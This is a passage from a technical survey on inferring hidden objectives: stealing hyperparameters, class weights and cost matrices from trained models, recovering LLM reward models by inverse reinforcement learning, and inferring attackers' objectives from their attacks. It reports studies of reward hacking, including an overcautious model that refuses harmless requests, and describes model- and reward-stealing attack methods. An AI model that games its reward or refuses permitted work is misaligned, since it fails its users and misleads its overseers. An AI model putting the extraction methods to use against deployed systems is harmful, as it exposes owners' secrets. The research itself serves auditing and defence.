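The loss L measures how badly the model fits the training data. The penalty R grows with the size of the parameters, which makes the model less likely to fit noise. The regularisation weight λ sets how much the penalty counts, and companies may keep it secret because finding a good value takes a lot of computation. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, showed how to recover λ. The same method extends to the costs of mistakes, although λ itself is not one of these costs.

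At a minimum, the gradient of the objective is zero:

∇L(θ) + λ · ∇R(θ) = 0

An attacker who has the training data and the parameters can compute both gradients, which leaves λ as the only unknown. Each parameter gives one linear equation in λ. There are usually many more equations than unknowns, so Wang and Gong use the least-squares solution, the λ that comes closest to satisfying all the equations.

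For example, suppose a company fits a line through the origin to the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), with λ times the squared slope as the penalty (author's example). A slope of 2 would fit perfectly, but the company's model has a slope of 1. With a squared-error loss, setting the gradient to zero gives

1 × (2 − 1) + 2 × (4 − 2) = λ × 1

so λ = 5.

Wang and Gong tested the attack on six public datasets, with values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000. For several regression methods, the estimate of λ was off by less than one part in 10,000. The attack also worked on logistic regression, support vector machines and small neural networks. It was most accurate for ridge regression, where a formula gives the exact minimum. Other training methods stop near the minimum without reaching it. Wang and Gong prove that the error in λ is proportional to the remaining distance when that distance is small.

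The attacker also has to know which learning algorithm produced the model, because two algorithms with different values of λ can arrive at the same parameters. In that case, the attacker can't tell from the model alone which algorithm and λ were used.

Unlike most outsiders, Wang and Gong's attacker has the training data, because the attacker is a customer who uploads it to a cloud service and pays the service to train a model. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey of model stealing, describes two modes that Amazon and Microsoft offered. In the more expensive mode, the service searches for good settings and doesn't disclose them. In the cheaper mode, the customer supplies the settings. A customer who can steal the settings from a small job in the expensive mode can use them to run the full job in the cheaper one.

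### Getting the parameters from scores

Some services don't show customers the parameters either. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how to calculate them from the scores that a service returns. In logistic regression, the logarithm of the odds is a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = θ_1 x_1 + … + θ_d x_d + β

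Each query gives one linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 random queries are usually enough to solve for them. On Amazon's service, Tramèr and colleagues copied two of their own models exactly with 650 and 1,485 queries. When they used only labels, their attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries for some types of model.

Deep networks are harder to copy. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025), which covers one family of these networks, distinguishes five kinds of output. They range from the top label alone, which leaks the least information, to the raw scores before the network converts them to probabilities, which leak the most. Two papers from September 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* and *Beyond Scalar Probes*, continue this work.

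Wang and Gong combined the two attacks on Amazon's service, using a dataset of bank customers. They trained a logistic regression on 3% of the training data, extracted its parameters with 200 queries and calculated λ. They then used that λ to train on all the data. This cost $0.16, compared with $1.02 for letting the service tune on the full dataset, and the resulting accuracy differed by 0.92%. An ordinary model trained on 15% of the data cost about as much as the attack, but its accuracy differed by 5.1%. The stolen λ was therefore accurate enough to be useful, though Wang and Gong don't report how close it was to the value the service had chosen.

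### How much rounding helps

A company can make the attacker's equations less accurate by rounding the parameters it publishes. Wang and Gong rounded them to between one and five decimal places. Even rounding to one decimal changed no model's performance by more than 2%. The effect on the attack depended on the penalty. On one dataset, rounding to one decimal multiplied the error in the estimate of λ by about 10^11 for ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the parameters. For LASSO, which penalises their absolute values, it multiplied the error by only about 100, and the estimates stayed within roughly 0.1% of the true value on every dataset.

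This is because rounding changes the gradient of the ridge regression penalty a lot but rarely changes the gradient of the LASSO penalty. The ridge gradient is proportional to the parameters, which are often small, while the LASSO gradient depends only on their signs.

Another defence is to round the scores. *ES Attack* (2020) found that this did little to stop attackers who train a copy of an image classifier on its outputs. Rounding to two decimals had no effect on any of the attacks tested. Rounding to one decimal weakened the paper's own attack but didn't stop it. With no decimals, the copy was still more than 80% accurate in most cases. However, these attackers wanted a model that behaves like the original, which takes less precision than solving for a secret number.

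When the owner applies costs after computing the posterior, rounded scores limit how precisely an observer can infer the cost ratio from a single label flip (author's calculation). The ImageNet defender changed its label at a score of about 2.4%. If scores are rounded to two decimals, the observer sees 0.02, which could be anything from 1.5% to 2.5%, so the cost ratio could be anywhere from 39 to 66. An observer who can alter the image gradually can estimate the ratio more precisely by noting where the displayed score changes from 1% to 2% and from 2% to 3%, then estimating where between those points the label flips.

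### From one secret weight to class weights

Class weights enter the objective in the same way as λ, so the zero-gradient method can recover them too. The derivation and the examples in this subsection are the author's. Let g_k be the gradient of the unweighted loss on the training examples of class k, and w_k the weight that the engineers gave to that class. At the minimum,

w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + … + w_K g_K = 0

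An attacker with the training data and the parameters can compute every g_k. The equations then determine the weights up to a common scale if, apart from scaling, only one combination of the gradients sums to zero. If the objective has a penalty, the sum also includes λ · ∇R(θ), and the attacker solves for λ as well. Wang and Gong use the same approach for a method with two secret penalty weights.

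In many models, the attacker doesn't even need the parameters. The last layer of a classifier usually adds a constant to each class's raw score, and the gradient with respect to that constant depends only on the posteriors. If the penalty doesn't apply to these constants, then for every class j

Σ_i w_{y_i} · p(j|x_i) = w_j · n_j

where the sum runs over the training examples, y_i is the true class of example i and n_j is the number of examples of class j. The weighted total of the probability that the model gives to class j must equal the weighted number of examples in that class.

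Suppose a hospital trains a pneumonia detector on 1,000 X-rays, of which 10 show pneumonia. The detector gives the 990 healthy X-rays an average pneumonia probability of 30%, and these probabilities add up to 297. It gives the 10 pneumonia X-rays an average of 70%, so their shortfalls from 100% add up to 3. By the equation, 3 times the weight on pneumonia equals 297 times the weight on healthy X-rays, so the ratio of the weights is 99 to 1. If the hospital had used equal weights, the two totals would have matched.

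With three classes, the attacker can use a table of average probabilities, like those Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy used. This one describes a training set of tumour images.

| Average probability given to | 600 images of benign type 1 | 300 images of benign type 2 | 100 malignant images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign type 1 | 80% | 20% | 12% |
| Benign type 2 | 10% | 70% | 6% |
| Malignant | 10% | 10% | 82% |

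The only weights that satisfy all three equations are in the ratio 1 to 1 to 5. In the malignant row, for example, 0.10 × 600 + 0.10 × 300 + 0.82 × 100 × 5 = 500, which equals 100 × 5.

Rounding the scores is a weak defence here, because the errors partly cancel when the attacker adds up many scores. In the pneumonia example, rounding every score to one decimal would typically change the estimated ratio by about 3%. Rounding would distort the estimate more with a thousand classes, where most probabilities would round to zero.

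### What the weights leave out

The recovered weights give one number per true class. The loss on an image depends only on the probability the model assigns to its true class, so the penalty is the same whichever wrong class gets the remaining probability. With three classes, the attacker learns two ratios, while a full cost matrix has five recoverable numbers. With a thousand classes, these counts are 999 and 998,999.

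Class weights can't express the tumour matrix, because calling a benign type 1 tumour malignant costs 3 and calling it benign type 2 costs 1, while a class weight assigns the same cost to both mistakes. With weights of 3 for each benign type and 10 for malignant, the classifier switches between either benign type and malignant at the right odds when the other benign type has no probability. But if the two benign types are equally likely, it predicts malignant when the probability of malignancy is above 13%, whereas the threshold under the full matrix is 20% (author's calculation). An attacker who recovers these weights can predict the classifier's labels, but will conclude that confusing the two benign types costs three times as much as it does.

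The weights may not reflect costs. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, note that engineers use weights to pursue an outside objective, such as avoiding expensive mistakes, and also to compensate for a class that is rare in the data. If the recovered weights are inversely proportional to the class sizes, the second explanation is more likely (author's inference).

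A bigger obstacle for the attacker is that large networks often fit their training examples almost perfectly. If a network gives the right class a probability of nearly 100% on every training image, all the gradients are close to zero and any weights satisfy the equations. If training is stopped early instead, the gradients don't add up to zero even with the right weights.

An attacker can get around the first problem with labelled cases the model hasn't seen. A class-weighted model multiplies the true odds by the ratio of the weights, so its log-odds are too high by a constant. *A weighted-likelihood framework for class imbalance in Bayesian prediction models* (2025) measured calibration by fitting a line that predicts observed outcomes from stated probabilities. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. In a simulated example, the unweighted model came closer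 to these values than the weighted one, especially for the intercept.

The intercept of such a line, fitted to the logarithms of the odds, should reveal the weights (author's derivation). For the pneumonia detector with a weight of 99, it would be −log 99, or about −4.6. Caplin and colleagues use a model of how weighting distorts scores to recover the true likelihoods, and tested this on pneumonia detection. An observer could use the same relationship to estimate the weights instead. This requires scores for cases with known diagnoses, but not the training data or the model's parameters. Like the threshold methods described earlier, it can't separate costs from base rates.

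### Making only the costly mistakes hard to cause

Engineers can also use a cost matrix to decide which attacks a network should resist, as Zhang and Evans did in *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*. For an image x of class B and a wrong class A, let J(x,A) be a lower bound on the raw score of B minus that of A under any change the attacker can make within a fixed limit. If J(x,A) is positive, no allowed change can make the network score A above B, and the image is certified against that mistake.

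Ordinary robust training tries to make J large for every wrong class. Zhang and Evans care only about mistakes that have a cost. Their objective is the usual loss on unaltered images plus α times

Σ_B (1/N_B) Σ_{i in B} log( 1 + Σ_A C(A,B) · exp(−J(x_i,A)) )

where N_B is the number of training images in class B, and α sets how much robustness counts compared with accuracy. A mistake with zero cost drops out of the formula, so training makes no effort to prevent it. The larger C(A,B) is, the more the objective falls when J(x,A) rises.

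The experiments with equal costs measure the robust error, the share of images in the relevant classes that can't be certified against every costly mistake. The table compares networks trained to resist all mistakes equally with networks trained on a matrix that gives the listed mistakes a cost of 1 and all others 0. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

| Costly mistakes | Classification error, no matrix | Classification error, with matrix | Robust error, no matrix | Robust error, with matrix |
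|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: 0 read as 2 | 3.39% | 2.68% | 0.92% | 0.31% |
| MNIST: 6 read as 5 | 3.39% | 2.49% | 3.55% | 0.42% |
| MNIST: 4 read as 9 | 3.39% | 3.00% | 10.08% | 1.02% |
| MNIST: 8 read as any other digit | 3.39% | 3.37% | 22.28% | 5.75% |
| MNIST: any odd digit misread | 3.39% | 3.30% | 14.45% | 9.97% |
| CIFAR-10: cat taken for plane | 31.80% | 28.63% | 9.30% | 2.60% |
| CIFAR-10: dog taken for anything else | 31.80% | 30.69% | 57.20% | 28.90% |

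The gains are generally largest when few mistakes are costly, because training can then focus on preventing those. The new objective also has a separate term for accuracy on unaltered images, which the comparison networks' objective lacks. That term, rather than the cost matrix, could explain some of the lower classification errors (author's inference).

To test unequal costs, Zhang and Evans imagined a forger who alters the digits on cheques. Reading a digit as a larger one costs the square of the difference, so reading a 1 as a 9 costs 64. They measured the robust cost, which is the total cost of the mistakes that can't be ruled out, divided by the number of images. Training with the matrix lowered the robust cost from 2.245 to 0.947 and raised the classification error from 3.39% to 3.47%.

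The robust cost overstates the damage an attacker can do, because it adds up the costs of several mistakes for the same image when only one can happen. With a slightly different version of the forger's matrix, a network with no robust training had a robust cost of 85.2. Even if every attack on it succeeded and caused the highest-cost mistake, the average cost would be about 29 (author's calculation).

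That version also included a network trained with the costs but without protection against attacks. Its average cost on unaltered images was 0.016, compared with 0.054 for an ordinary network. Its robust cost was the same 85.2, so training with the costs reduced the cost of accidental mistakes but gave no guarantee against those caused by an attacker.

### The smoothing version

The bounds that Zhang and Evans used are practical only for small networks. Xin and colleagues, whose latest version appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, replaced them with randomised smoothing. The classifier adds random noise to an image many times, labels each noisy copy and outputs the most common label. If the correct class gets a share p_B of these votes and the strongest wrong class gets p_A, no change smaller than

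(σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_B) − Φ⁻¹(p_A) ]

can alter the output. Here σ is the strength of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes.

Xin and colleagues calculate p_A from the costly wrong classes only. Suppose a benign type 1 tumour gets 70% of the votes for its own class, 25% for benign type 2 and 5% for malignant, with σ = 0.5 (author's example). The standard formula guarantees the label against changes of up to 0.30. If the owner cares only about false alarms, the calculation uses the 5% for malignant instead of the 25% for benign type 2, and the guarantee extends to 0.54.

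During training, Xin and colleagues penalize each costly mistake whose guaranteed distance is positive but below a target. The penalty is the shortfall multiplied by the mistake's cost. They compare this with giving the sensitive classes a larger weight in the loss. The table shows the share of sensitive CIFAR-10 images that each approach certified against costly mistakes, for changes of up to 0.5.

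| Training | All mistakes about one class are costly | One particular mistake is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Best method without costs | 27.3% | 58.0% |
| Best method with class weights | 53.5% | 80.4% |
| Penalty for each costly mistake | 54.8% | 92.4% |

Overall accuracy was between 65.7% and 67.5% for every network in the table. Class weights did almost as well as the new penalty when all mistakes about a class were equally costly, but did worse when only one kind of mistake was costly. A class weight applies equally to every mistake about that class, which also limits what an attacker can learn by recovering the weights.

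On the skin-lesion images, with the 10 to 1 costs mentioned earlier, the new method lowered the robust cost to 1.17, from 1.41 for the best method without costs. The classifier recognised 41.3% of malignant lesions, up from 25.0%, but still missed more than half.

### What an outsider could learn from which classes get confused

These networks resist some mistakes more than others, but an outsider can't identify the costly ones just by attacking every pair of classes and seeing which attacks fail, because resistance varies between pairs even without a cost matrix. Digits that look alike, for example, are easier to confuse. In the network that Zhang and Evans trained to resist all mistakes equally, 0.26% of the 1s could not be certified against being read as 9s, while 10% of the 9s could not be certified against being read as 4s.

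This makes it hard to spot a protected pair within a single network. When Zhang and Evans protected 4s from being read as 9s, the robust error for that mistake fell to 1.02%. The robust error for reading a 0 as a 2 was 0.92% without any protection. An observer who saw only these two rates couldn't tell which pair had been protected.

The observer therefore needs a baseline, such as a surrogate trained on similar data to resist all mistakes equally. The protected pair stands out against it because the pair's error rate is about a tenth of what similarity alone would produce. The baseline has to resemble the defender's network, since differences in design or training data could also change which pairs are easily confused. Training several surrogates would show how much the error rates vary for reasons unrelated to costs (author's suggestion).

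A comparison like this shows which mistakes are costly more reliably than how costly they are. In the table of results, the three single mistakes on MNIST all had a cost of 1, but protection reduced their robust errors by factors of about 3, 8 and 10. An observer who treated these factors as costs would wrongly conclude that reading a 4 as a 9 was three times as bad as reading a 0 as a 2.

The training objective is another reason costs are hard to measure this way (author's derivation). Multiplying C(A,B) by 10 has the same effect on the formula as subtracting log 10, about 2.3, from J. A tenfold difference in cost therefore acts like a fixed shift in the difference between two raw scores, and differences in how similar the classes look can easily hide it.

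An outsider without access to the network also can't compute the certified rates and has to estimate them from real attacks. Ten classes have 90 ordered pairs, so testing 100 images per pair takes 9,000 attacks, each of which may need many queries. Even 100 images per pair may be too few. Of Zhang and Evans's 980 test images of the digit 0, nine couldn't be certified against being read as 2 without protection, and three couldn't with it.

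If the attacker has the training data, the parameters and the exact objective, the zero-gradient method could in principle recover the whole matrix, because each mistake has its own term in the formula, unlike in ordinary class weighting (author's inference). The equations are no longer linear, but there is one per parameter, and a network has far more parameters than the 90 costs of a ten-class problem. In practice the gradient would not be zero, because Zhang and Evans chose the version of each network that performed best on separate validation images, whether or not training had reached a minimum.

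The unprotected pairs are the mistakes that the defender minds least. Finding them helps an attacker whose goal differs from what the defender fears. Suppose a bank worries only about digits being read as smaller ones and trains its network to resist only those errors. The training then gives no protection against a forger who wants a 1 read as a 9.

The same information is less useful to an attacker who wants to cause the greatest loss, because the costliest mistakes are also the best protected. If protection cuts an attack's success rate from 10% to 1%, the protected mistake is the better target only if it costs more than ten times as much as an unprotected one with a 10% success rate. But the guarantees hold only for changes within the limit chosen in training. An attacker who can make larger changes, perhaps because no person looks at the images, could use the list of protected pairs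 to choose targets.

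## Language models: inferring the reward behind the answers

A language model has no cost matrix, but developers usually tune it with a reward that plays a similar part. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements by scoring answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. The score is the reward, and a high reward corresponds to a low cost. Like class weights, the reward acts only during training, so an outsider has to infer it from what the finished model writes.

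Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell presented it in 2000 as a way to model how people and animals learn and to obtain rewards for training machines. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe text generation as a series of decisions, each of which adds a token to the text so far. The result of each decision is certain, so only the reward is missing from the description.

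### Recovering a toxicity reward

In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues applied IRL to models whose reward they knew, so that they could compare the recovered reward with the original. They used two Pythia models from 2023, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, both far smaller than commercial models. The original reward was a toxicity classifier's score with the sign reversed, so insults and threats received low rewards.

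Their method takes an answer y⁺ from the tuned model and an answer y⁻ to the same prompt from the model before tuning. It then looks for a reward R̂ such that

R̂(y⁺) − R̂(y⁻) ≥ δ

where δ is a positive margin. This resembles the inequality that a classifier's label gives, except that the margin rules out the useless all-zero solution. To keep the search manageable, R̂ is a weighted sum of numbers that the untuned model computes internally for each text, and only the weights are unknown.

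The 2026 review relays the objection that margin methods require the demonstrated behaviour to beat every alternative by at least a fixed amount, δ. A mildly rude answer and a vicious one would both have to lose to a polite answer by at least δ, even if the true reward barely separates the mildly rude answer from the polite one (author's example).

In a small demonstration, Joselowitz and colleagues had the 70-million-parameter model complete sentences with an adjective. Before RLHF, 217 of 500 adjectives were on a list of non-toxic ones, and afterwards 499 were. The recovered reward had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.90, so it classified about 80% of a balanced set of sentences correctly (author's calculation).

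The main experiment used 2,000 online comments, half of them toxic, with 500 set aside for testing. The October 2025 version of the paper gives accuracies of 84.15% for the smaller model's recovered reward and 88.52% for the larger one's, although its abstract gives "up to 85%". The error rates in its appendix imply accuracies of 74.6% and 84.6% (author's calculation).

A recovered reward can detect toxicity well without matching the original reward. By the appendix's figures, the larger model's recovered reward and the original were about equally accurate on the test comments, at 84.6% and 83.4%, but they disagreed on 28% of them. Two classifiers with these accuracies and unrelated errors would disagree on about 27% (author's calculations). There is therefore little sign that the recovered reward copied the original's particular mistakes, which an attacker would most want to know.

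The training procedure may explain this. Joselowitz and colleagues say they drew the toxic and non-toxic texts from the labelled comments, and they call these texts perfect demonstrations. The comments seem to have stood in for the outputs of an ideally tuned model. If so, this part of the study is close to training an ordinary toxicity classifier.

Joselowitz and colleagues also used the recovered rewards to tune the models again. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the smaller model's probability of a toxic continuation was 12.4% before RLHF, 6.7% after RLHF with the original reward and 6.2% after RLHF with the recovered one. For the larger model, the three figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%, so even the original reward had made little difference.

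In another set of runs, RLHF barely changed most texts' toxicity scores. The reward recovered from the smaller model then classified every comment as non-toxic, and the reward recovered from the larger model identified only 18.4% of the toxic ones. The method learns from the difference between the tuned and untuned models, which was almost zero in these runs.

### One model, many rewards

The smaller model's training ran for 60 epochs and produced a slightly different reward after each. Eight of these rewards sorted the comments about equally well but gave them very different scores. Some gave large positive scores to polite comments, while others gave large negative scores to toxic ones.

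Some of that variation is harmless. Suppose one reward gives a polite answer 5 and an insult −1, and another gives them 1 and −5 (author's example). The gap is 6 in both cases, so RLHF would favour the polite answer equally strongly with either. All 60 rewards came from the same data and the same training run, so their differences are weak evidence about what different people want. Joselowitz and colleagues nonetheless see the variety as a strength, because each reward might reflect a different human preference and a developer could choose among them.

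*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) treats ambiguity about the reward as harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended use. In the tumour example, the ambiguity between cost matrices A and B is harmless for predicting labels but not for estimating damage.

Rewards that match on the observed answers can still differ on unobserved ones. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) show how this can cause problems in *The Alignment Auditor*, a follow-up from the same group. Using models with up to 8 billion parameters, they estimated a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward, and the distribution narrowed with each of five rounds of new data. When they tuned a model with the average reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing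 repetitive, off-topic or broken-off text. With the rewards from later rounds this stopped, and toxicity fell about as much as with the original reward.

Helpfulness was harder to recover. The inferred reward scored the tuned model's answer higher than the untuned model's in 72.5% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter model and 72.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing would give 50%.

### Using a recovered reward to find reward hacking

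The broken-off text is an example of reward hacking, in which a model scores highly by exploiting flaws in its reward. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to recover rewards in enough detail to find and repair such flaws.

RLHF usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the untuned model. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the untuned model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) the tuned model's probability. If β is the strength of the penalty and training reaches its optimum, then

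π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( R(x,y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the untuned model gives two answers a probability of 20% each, and the tuned model gives them 40% and 10%. Tuning has changed the odds between them from 1 to 1 to 4 to 1, so their rewards differ by β · log 4, or about 1.4β (author's example).

Beigi and colleagues assumed that an observer sees only sampled answers, without their probabilities. They trained a separate network to pick the tuned model's answer out of a group that also contained four answers from the untuned model. If the network's score for answer i is R̂(x,y_i), it gives that answer the probability

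exp( R̂(x,y_i) ) / Σ_j exp( R̂(x,y_j) )

of being the tuned one. Z(x) and the untuned model's probabilities cancel out of this formula, so the network can learn the reward without calculating either.

They tested this on Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, with five known reward models and about 50,000 pairs of answers. The rank correlation between the recovered and known rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. The paper's introduction gives this figure as at least 0.89 for all five, which contradicts its results. The recovered and known rewards gave the same answer the higher score in 84% to 88% of cases.

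Beigi and colleagues then used the recovered reward to tune a copy of the untuned model. In one comparison, this produced 94% of the improvement from the original tuning (author's calculation). Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs of answers without a separate reward, produced 99%. An outsider who only wants to copy the model's behaviour therefore does not need to infer its reward.

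Researchers can use the reward to see which properties of an answer raise its score. Beigi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each input with a few active features from a large set, to split the score into contributions from individual features. They flagged a feature as hacking if it contributed far more than usual to the scores of answers already known to be hacked. They flagged 22 features for a model that wrote overlong answers, covering habits such as restating points and adding unnecessary caveats. For an overcautious model, they flagged 19, including features for stock refusal phrases.

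The table compares several ways of tuning. The first column of results shows how far a deliberately flawed reward overrated the model's answers in one experiment. The other two columns come from the experiment on overcaution. InfoRM is an earlier method for training reward models that are harder to exploit.

| Tuning method | Excess of flawed reward over true reward | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
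|---|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 1.86 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Stronger penalty for leaving the untuned model | 1.42 | 18.2% | 88.2% |
| InfoRM | 1.08 | 14.5% | 90.5% |
| Recovered reward without hacking features | 0.62 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Recovered reward that penalises hacking features | 0.41 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

The last method did best on all three measures. However, it needed roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacked answers, whereas a general remedy such as the stronger penalty uses none. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to kinds of hacking that someone has already recognised.

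### Where the comparison with a cost matrix holds

Beigi and colleagues prove that their method can recover the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every possible answer to one prompt doesn't change how those answers compare. These constants correspond to the column constants of a cost matrix. The scale of the reward is also unknown unless the observer knows β.

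The untuned model corresponds to the classifier's posterior (this comparison is the author's). Just as an observer needs an estimate of the posterior to infer costs from a label, they need to know how polite the model was before tuning to infer anything about the reward from a polite answer. An outsider who substitutes a different untuned model will mistake the difference between it and the original for an effect of the reward. In the example with two answers, if the substitute already favoured the better one by 4 to 1, the reward would appear not to distinguish between them. Outsiders can sample from the original untuned model only if the developer has released it.

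In one respect, a language model's outputs are more informative than a classifier's. A minimum-cost classifier always picks the lowest-cost prediction, whereas a language model usually picks at random, with better answers more likely, so the frequencies show how much better they are. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out exactly which rewards produce the same behaviour in each case. If an agent always chooses the best option, its behaviour stays the same under any change to the reward that preserves the best options. Fewer changes go undetected if the agent's choice probabilities depend on how good each option is. If the tumour classifier had chosen its labels this way, the observer could have told matrices A and B apart (author's inference).

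For text, the remaining ambiguity in the reward is mostly about when it arrives. The model would behave identically whether the reward for a polite answer came at the first word or the last. Shifting the reward this way changes the total for a complete answer only by a constant that depends on the prompt (author's derivation).

### Where it breaks

A cost matrix has a limited number of entries, while a reward function covers every possible text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible 20-token answers (author's calculation). The observer therefore has to assume the reward depends on a limited set of features and extrapolate from the available answers. If those features don't capture something the developer rewarded, such as factual accuracy, more data of the same kind won't reveal it.

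Bou and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty of the inferred reward to identify texts where the reward can't be trusted. They found a correlation of 0.989 between this uncertainty and a text's distance from the training data. But in their model both quantities grow with the size of the text's features, so a high correlation is nearly automatic (author's inference). It doesn't show that the reward is wrong more often where the uncertainty is greater.

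Training also stops short of its optimum, whereas a classifier that applies its cost matrix in a final step follows the matrix exactly. The formula linking reward to probabilities assumes a perfectly tuned model, but real training explores only some of the possible answers, and developers may stop it early because too much optimisation encourages reward hacking. The recovered reward therefore reflects what the model learned, which may differ from what the developer rewarded. Beigi and colleagues accept this and aim only for a reward that explains how tuning changed the model's behaviour. In their tests, the recovered reward was still close to the one used in training, but they used the same kind of training throughout and could sample freely from the model before and after tuning.

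Joselowitz, Bou, Beigi and their colleagues all wanted to audit or improve models, not attack them. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports that a reward inferred from a model can be used to attack it. This is the closest reported example of what Hartnett and colleagues proposed studying, which was inference followed by attack.

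## The reverse problem: inferring the attacker's objective from its attacks

Like the observers described so far, a defender who finds altered inputs sees what someone did and wants to know what they were after. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) proposes a general method for inferring this. It found that a defender can often reproduce an attacker's behaviour almost perfectly while being wrong about the attacker's objective.

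### Three unknowns

Choi and colleagues describe an attacker by its knowledge, capability and objective. Its knowledge is its version of the defender's model, which may be a surrogate. Its capability is the set of changes it can make to an input, and its objective is the effect on the model's outputs that it tries to maximise. Together, these determine the predicted attack α_opt(x) on any input x.

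The defender works backwards from k observed attacks α_1 to α_k and the original inputs x_1 to x_k. It looks for the attacker whose predicted attacks come closest to the observed ones:

minimise Σ_i ‖ α_i − α_opt(x_i; knowledge, capability, objective) ‖

To test one candidate attacker, the defender has to solve k attack problems. The defender also needs the inputs as they were before the attacker changed them, which a spam filter would rarely have. And it must already know the general form of the three unknowns, so that it only has to infer their numerical values.

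For a linear model, which multiplies the input by a matrix M, the attacker chooses the change α that maximises

‖V M α‖ subject to ‖G α‖ ≤ r

M is the attacker's idea of the model, V weights the outputs by how much the attacker cares about them, G describes how hard each change is, and r is the limit on changes. This notation is simplified from the paper's. The objective measures only the size of a shift in the outputs, so it can't represent a fraudster who wants a larger loan but not a smaller one. A cost matrix can distinguish between mistakes in opposite directions.

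### Many attackers behind one attack

Suppose a bank's model uses an applicant's stated income to set the size of a loan and their stated years in their current job to set the interest rate. A fraudster inflates the income as much as possible and leaves the job history alone. Each of the three attackers in the table would do this (the example is the author's). The table's values are the ones each attacker expects.

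| Attacker | Value of faking income | Value of faking job history | Both values if the bank gives income 60% less weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares twice as much about the loan size as about the interest rate | 2 | 1 | 0.8 and 1 |
| Cares equally about both, but finds job history three times as hard to fake | 1 | 0.33 | 0.4 and 0.33 |
| Cares equally about both, but believes that income has twice its real effect | 2 | 1 | 2 and 1, if the attacker doesn't notice |

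Compared with an attacker that has no special features, the first attacker has a different objective, the second a different capability and the third different knowledge. Choi and colleagues state a general theorem for linear models that, for any attack, if any two of these three unknowns are fixed, some value of the third makes that attack optimal.

The proof for the objective starts by rescaling the attack. Let u = Gα/r, so that the limit on changes becomes ‖u‖ ≤ 1. The attacker then maximises ‖V M G⁻¹ u‖, and the best u is the direction that the matrix V M G⁻¹ stretches most. Now take an observed attack, rescale it to get u*, and pick any matrix S that stretches u* more than any other direction. If V = S G M⁻¹, then

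V M G⁻¹ = S G M⁻¹ M G⁻¹ = S

so the observed attack is optimal for an attacker with this V. Many matrices stretch u* most, and each gives a different objective that explains the attack.

This proof uses M⁻¹, which exists only if the model has as many outputs as inputs, so the proof doesn't cover a spam filter that outputs a single score. For that filter, V is one number that has no effect on the best attack, so an attack on the filter reveals nothing about V. For the same reason, if an attack differs from what the attacker's assumed knowledge and capability predict, a different V can't explain the difference (author's inference).

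The original input x doesn't appear in the linear attacker's problem, so the best attack is the same for every input. After seeing one such attack, a defender learns nothing more about the attacker's objective from seeing others.

### What the experiments recovered

Choi and colleagues tested the method on simulated attackers whose true characteristics they knew. In the case they describe in full, the defender knows the attacker's capability and objective and infers only the attacker's knowledge. A real defender would probably know none of the three.

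They scored reconstruction and recovery separately. Reconstruction measures how well the inferred attacker predicts attacks on new inputs, and recovery measures how close its parameters are to the true ones. A score of 1 is perfect on both, and 0 is no better than the defender's initial guess. A negative recovery score means the inferred parameters are further from the truth than that guess. The table shows recovery on synthetic data. The polynomial models are of degree 2, so they also use squares and products of the features.

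| Features | Capability, linear | Capability, polynomial | Objective, linear | Objective, polynomial | Knowledge, linear | Knowledge, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.02–0.34 |
| 12 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.46–0.50 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.64–0.72 |

Reconstruction was at least 0.95 throughout, partly because the table includes only the versions of the method that reached 0.95.

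For capability in linear models, the defender also received the eigenvalues of the true matrix, which show how much the attacker's reach varies between directions but not which directions are easy. With two features, only one angle is missing, and a single attack supplies it. With 16 features, 120 angles are missing, and the direction of an attack supplies only 15 numbers (author's calculation). That would explain why the score falls from 1.00 to 0.07.

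Polynomial models reveal more because the best attack differs from one input to the next, so each attack adds information. With 12 features, 100 attacks were enough to give the defender recovery scores of about 1 for capability and objective, but the score for knowledge stayed at around 0.5 even with 5,000 attacks.

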